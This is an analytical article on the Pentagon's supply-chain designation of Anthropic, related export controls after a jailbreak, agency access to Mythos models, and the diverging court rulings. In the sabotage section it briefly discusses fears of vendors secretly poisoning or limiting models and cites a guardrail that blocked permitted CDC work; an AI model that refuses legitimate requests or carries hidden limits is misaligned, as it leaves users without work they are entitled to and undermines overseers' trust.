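Michael said the move had "been great". He reported that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had led the failed negotiations, so he had a motive to say so. But the Pentagon had been using older Claude models without the latest updates, so its users may well have preferred the newer replacements.

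One official at the same conference was less positive, telling Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build AI agents or connect the models to their email. This complaint is more about the platform than about losing Claude, and adding Claude to GenAI.mil would not have solved it.

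### Whether agencies can get Mythos 5.2

Civilian agencies can use Mythos 5.2 for cyber defense if their security teams pass a check. Verified public-sector security teams have had access since 30 November through AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The less restricted Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are also available there.

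This arrangement is much more ordinary than the one in the spring, when chief information officers did not know whom to ask. GovCloud may also reduce the risk of another accidental cutoff. Amazon designed it partly for data that export rules keep from foreigners, so Anthropic might be able to keep serving American agencies there even if it had to withdraw a model elsewhere.

A Pentagon office that wanted Mythos 5.2 would still need an exemption or a change of mind from Hegseth. In October, Anthropic was still advertising that some Claude models in GovCloud were authorized for Pentagon work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. That authorization means the service is secure enough for the data, but it does not override the Section 4713 designation, which the appeals court upheld on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting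 of Anthropic*, 2026).

### One dispute or two

The export controls and the designation were legally separate. Commerce imposed the controls under export law over the safeguards on a public product, while the Pentagon made the designation under procurement law after a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic itself might sabotage military systems, whereas the concern in June was that outsiders would misuse an Anthropic model.

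Sacks denied that the controls had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support him. The warning came from Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic with no obvious interest in helping Hegseth. Sacks also said he hoped Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible, whereas Trump had declared in February that the government would never do business with the company again. Commerce dropped its controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon kept its designation into the autumn.

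Officials were openly split over Anthropic by September. Lutnick, whose department had imposed the controls, told Axios, "We trust Anthropic." The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. The White House was probably not running a single campaign against Anthropic, since its officials contradicted each other in public.

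Others saw a connection. Hegseth wrote on X the day after the shutdown that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to end its contract. His post is weak evidence of motive, since he was claiming vindication for his own decision and had no reported part in the new one. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". No other company had a model that the administration put in the same class, so there was no comparable case to show which it was.

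Lutnick's explanation of the thaw is better evidence of a link. "They've done what we asked," he said. "They're back on the right side." He may have meant that Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, but the second sentence is more about loyalty than software. Curi also reports that personality differences with Amodei had made the earlier conflict worse, and that Anthropic had been giving another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House. Brown's larger role suggests that the disagreement was not purely technical.

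Most plausibly, the jailbreak was a real concern and bad relations made the response harsher. By June, Amodei had been refusing officials' requests for months, and they had little patience left when he told them the problem was narrow. A company on better terms with the White House might have had a week to fix the guardrails instead of 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

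## What the courts decided about the designation

On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on Anthropic's Section 3252 designation, the presidential directive and the Hegseth directive. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to uphold the Section 4713 designation. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Anthropic, but under only one of the two statutes it invoked.

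### Why there were two cases

Anthropic had to split its challenge between two courts. Congress sends disputes over Section 4713 exclusions directly to the D.C. Circuit, and a company has 60 days from the notice to file, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. That rule does not cover the Section 3252 designation or the two social media posts, so Anthropic challenged those in a trial court. There it relied on the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unauthorized or badly reasoned.

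Because of the split, the courts considered different material. Lin reviewed all the February and March measures, including a ban on contractors that the government's lawyer could not defend. For the constitutional claims, she could also consider sworn statements from outside the Pentagon's file. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one designation, which covered only the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Lin's grounds in March

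In March, Lin had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. She thought it was, for three reasons that the law firm Fluet set out in its article for Chambers:

- The government had probably punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. It had lived with the two restrictions and praised the company, and it acted only after Anthropic aired the dispute in public.
- By barring Anthropic from federal work without warning, the government had probably also denied it due process, which the Fifth Amendment guarantees.
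- Section 3252 targets hidden sabotage by hostile actors, and Lin saw nothing like that in an open argument over contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered.

### What the August ruling changed

The August decision is final, not provisional. Parloff (2026) reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the 30 July hearing, that both sides had agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record. She confirmed all three of the grounds she gave in March in her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

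The government had by then scaled back its account of the danger. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered that a model running on a Pentagon system does not change by itself, and that the company cannot alter it or switch it off. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

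Michael did not repeat the claim in his second statement, filed on 24 March. Government lawyers warned instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". Lin took the shift as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. She also thought the new reason could not justify haste, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

The government's lawyers also conceded that the fear of secret changes would remain whatever rights the Pentagon had under its contract. Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting "all lawful uses", so its refusal alone did not explain them. This is one of the ruling's less convincing steps, because Hegseth's February ultimatum implies that he would have left the company alone if it had agreed.

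Still, the government had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and it had little evidence. Michael's memo repeatedly cited Anthropic's public statements, and he kept negotiating even after Hegseth signed the designation.

Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit ruling of 18 August, which faulted the Pentagon for listing Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a "Chinese military company" without due process. Under that ruling, the government must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no principled reason to treat the Section 3252 designation differently. A reply would also have been useful, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to a deployed model.

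Lin then decided two questions she had not decided in March. She ruled that eight civilian agencies, including Treasury, State, Energy and GSA, had acted unlawfully by ordering an end to the use of Anthropic's products. HHS, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission had taken only interim steps, so they won on that claim but still lost on the constitutional claims.

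Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president lacked any power to issue his order, holding that the few procurement statutes it cited in passing were not enough to show that he lacked constitutional authority. The order failed because of its motive and the lack of process. The ruling would probably not prevent a president from telling agencies to avoid a product for an ordinary reason, such as cost.

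Lin decided to cancel the Section 3252 designation and the Hegseth directive and to grant a permanent injunction, with the terms to follow in a separate order. The government had asked her to send the matter back to the Pentagon with the designation still in place, and its lawyer had predicted in July that the department would probably fix any faults and reach the same decision. Lin refused the request because she thought the faults went well beyond procedure. She also refused a seven-day pause, since the government had complied with the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. As in March, she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

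### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In April, when the appeals judges declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation, they said the case raised "novel and difficult questions". These included what counts as a supply-chain risk under the section and what need is urgent enough to justify the shortened procedure, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. At the argument on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that Hegseth had to look for a milder measure and that an obvious one was not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

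According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the court on 4 June that it had received the government's decision on reconsideration, the step the urgent procedure had postponed. A second petition, presumably against that decision, joined the first on 24 June. The court denied both in September.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the statute, whether the department or its contractors put it there, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under that wording, the risk is the continued use of Claude, so the Pentagon apparently did not have to show that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

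Katsas also treated weighing a new technology's risks as Hegseth's responsibility. He wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, so the free speech and due process claims failed too. Morse (2026) notes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the majority also approved the immediate exclusion on grounds of urgency.

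Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would be an odd reason to dissent, so the summary is most likely missing a "not". If so, she disagreed with the majority about the central question in the case, and her view of Section 4713 was close to Lin's view of Section 3252.

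The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the decision troubling. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it objected to the ruling's breadth and the uncertainty for contractors. The objection has force because any AI company could alter a future model, as the government feared Anthropic might, and almost any software vendor that ships updates could do something similar. If that possibility is enough to justify a designation, then whether a company is designated depends only on whether the agency head trusts it.

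### Whether an open refusal points to sabotage

Anthropic told the Pentagon what it would not allow, explained why, and declined to sign. Nobody has shown that it interfered with anything. The courts had to decide whether such a refusal is a reason to expect secret interference later.

The government's argument begins with the difficulty of inspecting Claude. A buyer can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specifications, but government lawyers said in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them that way, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, an NPR story. The Pentagon also needs new versions regularly, and the vendor could add a limit to each one without disclosing it.

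This could go wrong even if no one at Anthropic meant harm. A company that sincerely objects to mass surveillance might train its next model to refuse anything resembling it, and the model might then refuse a legitimate request during an operation. The government cited a small example from 2025, when a guardrail blocked permitted work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The government's lawyer, James Harlow, also relied on the unnamed executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He argued that the executive would not have asked unless the company was making a moral judgment, which it might build into a later model. Lin wanted to know what the executive had asked, but Harlow said the details were not suitable for the public record. The government's view was that a company reveals a motive when it announces its convictions, and that a judge is badly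 placed to predict what a defense secretary should fear from that company.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that a real saboteur would instead promise whatever the Pentagon wanted, keep the contract and do the damage quietly. He added that opacity and privileged access are features of every frontier AI company, so they do not distinguish Anthropic. Lin asked whether drones were so different, given that any shipment might contain hidden software. By August she had concluded that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and publicly defended its refusal.

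Anthropic has the better argument, though the government's is stronger than Lin allowed. The refusal is decent evidence of a motive to limit what Claude does. But sabotage also requires a willingness to deceive the customer, and Anthropic showed the opposite when it gave up military business over a promise it would not make. The incident at the health agency adds little, because it involved the ordinary commercial model. Punishing vendors for stating their limits openly also gives the next vendor a reason to keep quiet about its own, which should worry a department that fears hidden guardrails.

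The government's argument about contractors is stronger. Even if the Pentagon declines to buy Claude, a contractor could still build it into a larger system the Pentagon uses. Lin answered that Michael never raised this problem in his memo, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or debarred. But those rules help only if the government has grounds to suspend or debar a company, and openly declining a contract term isn't grounds for either. The D.C. Circuit majority specifically mentioned contractors, so it may have given this concern more weight.

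### How the two courts could disagree

The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an "adversary," and much of Lin's reasoning was that a stubborn vendor is not one. Section 4713 has no such requirement, so Katsas and Rao could uphold the designation under it without likening Anthropic to a foreign intelligence service.

The size of the punishment also mattered. A ban covering every federal agency, or a contractor's unrelated business, is hard to justify as a way to protect the military from a poisoned model. When Lin considered those measures together with the designation, retaliation was the natural explanation. The Section 4713 designation alone looks more like a customer's decision about whom to buy from.

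Courts give the government more leeway over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. They use a balancing test that the Supreme Court developed for public employees and later extended to contractors. Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had used its power to make an example of Anthropic for the rest of the industry. She added that Anthropic would win under the test anyway.

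But the statutes only partly explain the different rulings. Anthropic made much the same constitutional arguments in both courts, about designations that Hegseth made on the same day. Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process, and the D.C. Circuit majority found neither. The courts disagreed mostly about how far judges should look behind a defense secretary's stated reasons. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but party doesn't fully explain the split, because a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who did not join the majority.

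The majority's result also appears to conflict with the Hesai decision. Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a new precedent, very probably Hesai, on 19 August, the day after Hesai came out. The urgent procedure may reconcile the two, since Hesai allows exceptions for a proven emergency. But a decision that left Claude on military networks for another six months does not seem very urgent.

### Mythos and the draft guidance as evidence

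Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence against the government's case. She cited Amodei's 17 April meeting at the White House, news reports that OMB was setting up protocols for agencies to use the model, and reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The government gave her no evidence explaining why it would work this way with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

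She did not mention the draft guidance that Axios reported on 28 April. The OMB protocols she referred to match the coverage two weeks earlier of Barbaccia's email, a previous White House step.

She used this evidence in a fairly limited way, citing it in her discussion of free speech as a reason to doubt that the government's fear was genuine. She based her finding that the designation violated Section 3252 on the Pentagon's own file, and that finding would stand even if she had not mentioned Mythos.

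Lin also did not treat the Pentagon's continued use of Claude during the phase-out as proof against it, although before the July hearing she had asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. Harlow objected that the answer involved confidential information and events after the decision under review, and he asked for a week to consult the agencies. Mongan thought the question was relevant but did not want it to delay a judgment, and he said keeping a strong relationship with the government mattered to Anthropic. As far as he knew, most agencies had continued working with the company and two had paused contracts.

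In Washington, neither the Pentagon's continued use of Claude nor its interest in Mythos changed the outcome. Hegseth made his finding before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which may be why the model did not affect the original designation. Timing explains the decision on reconsideration less well, because Pentagon staff were already using Mythos Preview when Anthropic received that decision in June.

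On 12 May, the day Michael said publicly that his department was deploying Mythos, government lawyers wrote to the court to update statements in their brief and a declaration. The update hints that the government saw a difficulty, but the docket entry does not describe the changes, and the timing may be a coincidence.

### The position in early December

| Measure | Latest ruling | Position |
|---|---|---|
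| Section 4713 designation | Upheld on 25 September | In force at the Pentagon |
| Section 3252 designation | Unlawful, 27 August | Set aside |
| Hegseth directive | Unlawful, 27 August | Set aside |
| Presidential directive | Retaliatory and without due process, 27 August | Agencies under Lin's injunction may not carry it out |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A majority of the court's active judges must agree to a rehearing, and they rarely do. Morse wrote on 20 November that they probably would this time, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but a divided panel and a conflicting ruling in California are common reasons for the full court to rehear a case.

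The court does not appear to have acted on the request by early December. Granting the request would not by itself lift the designation, because the judges refused in April to suspend it while the case continues.

In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule, and Lin's final ruling has since left little of the appeal to decide. NPR reported in August that the government was expected to fight that ruling as well. The deadline to appeal is normally 60 days, which would have fallen in late October or a little later, but it is unclear whether the government appealed.

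### What this leaves for the White House

Almost nothing now prevents the White House from having civilian agencies use Anthropic's models. The Section 4713 designation never bound those agencies, and Lin ruled that the agencies in her case cannot act on the president's February order. Officials could still withdraw the order, which would help agencies outside the lawsuit. Lin placed no restrictions on the White House because she ruled in favor of the Executive Office of the President, which had taken no part in carrying out the ban.

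The September appeals court decision creates a new complication for civilian agencies, because any agency head can use Section 4713 and one who distrusts an AI company can now cite the ruling. The White House might therefore want agency heads to consult it before making a finding under that section, particularly if it hopes to keep several AI vendors in government.

Pentagon officials can no longer count on the courts to remove the designation and spare Trump from having to overrule Hegseth. But the D.C. Circuit did not order the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. The majority left it to the secretary to weigh the risks, and Hegseth could weigh them differently and narrow or withdraw the finding. He would not have to wait for the full court before doing so, and Anthropic would have no reason to sue.
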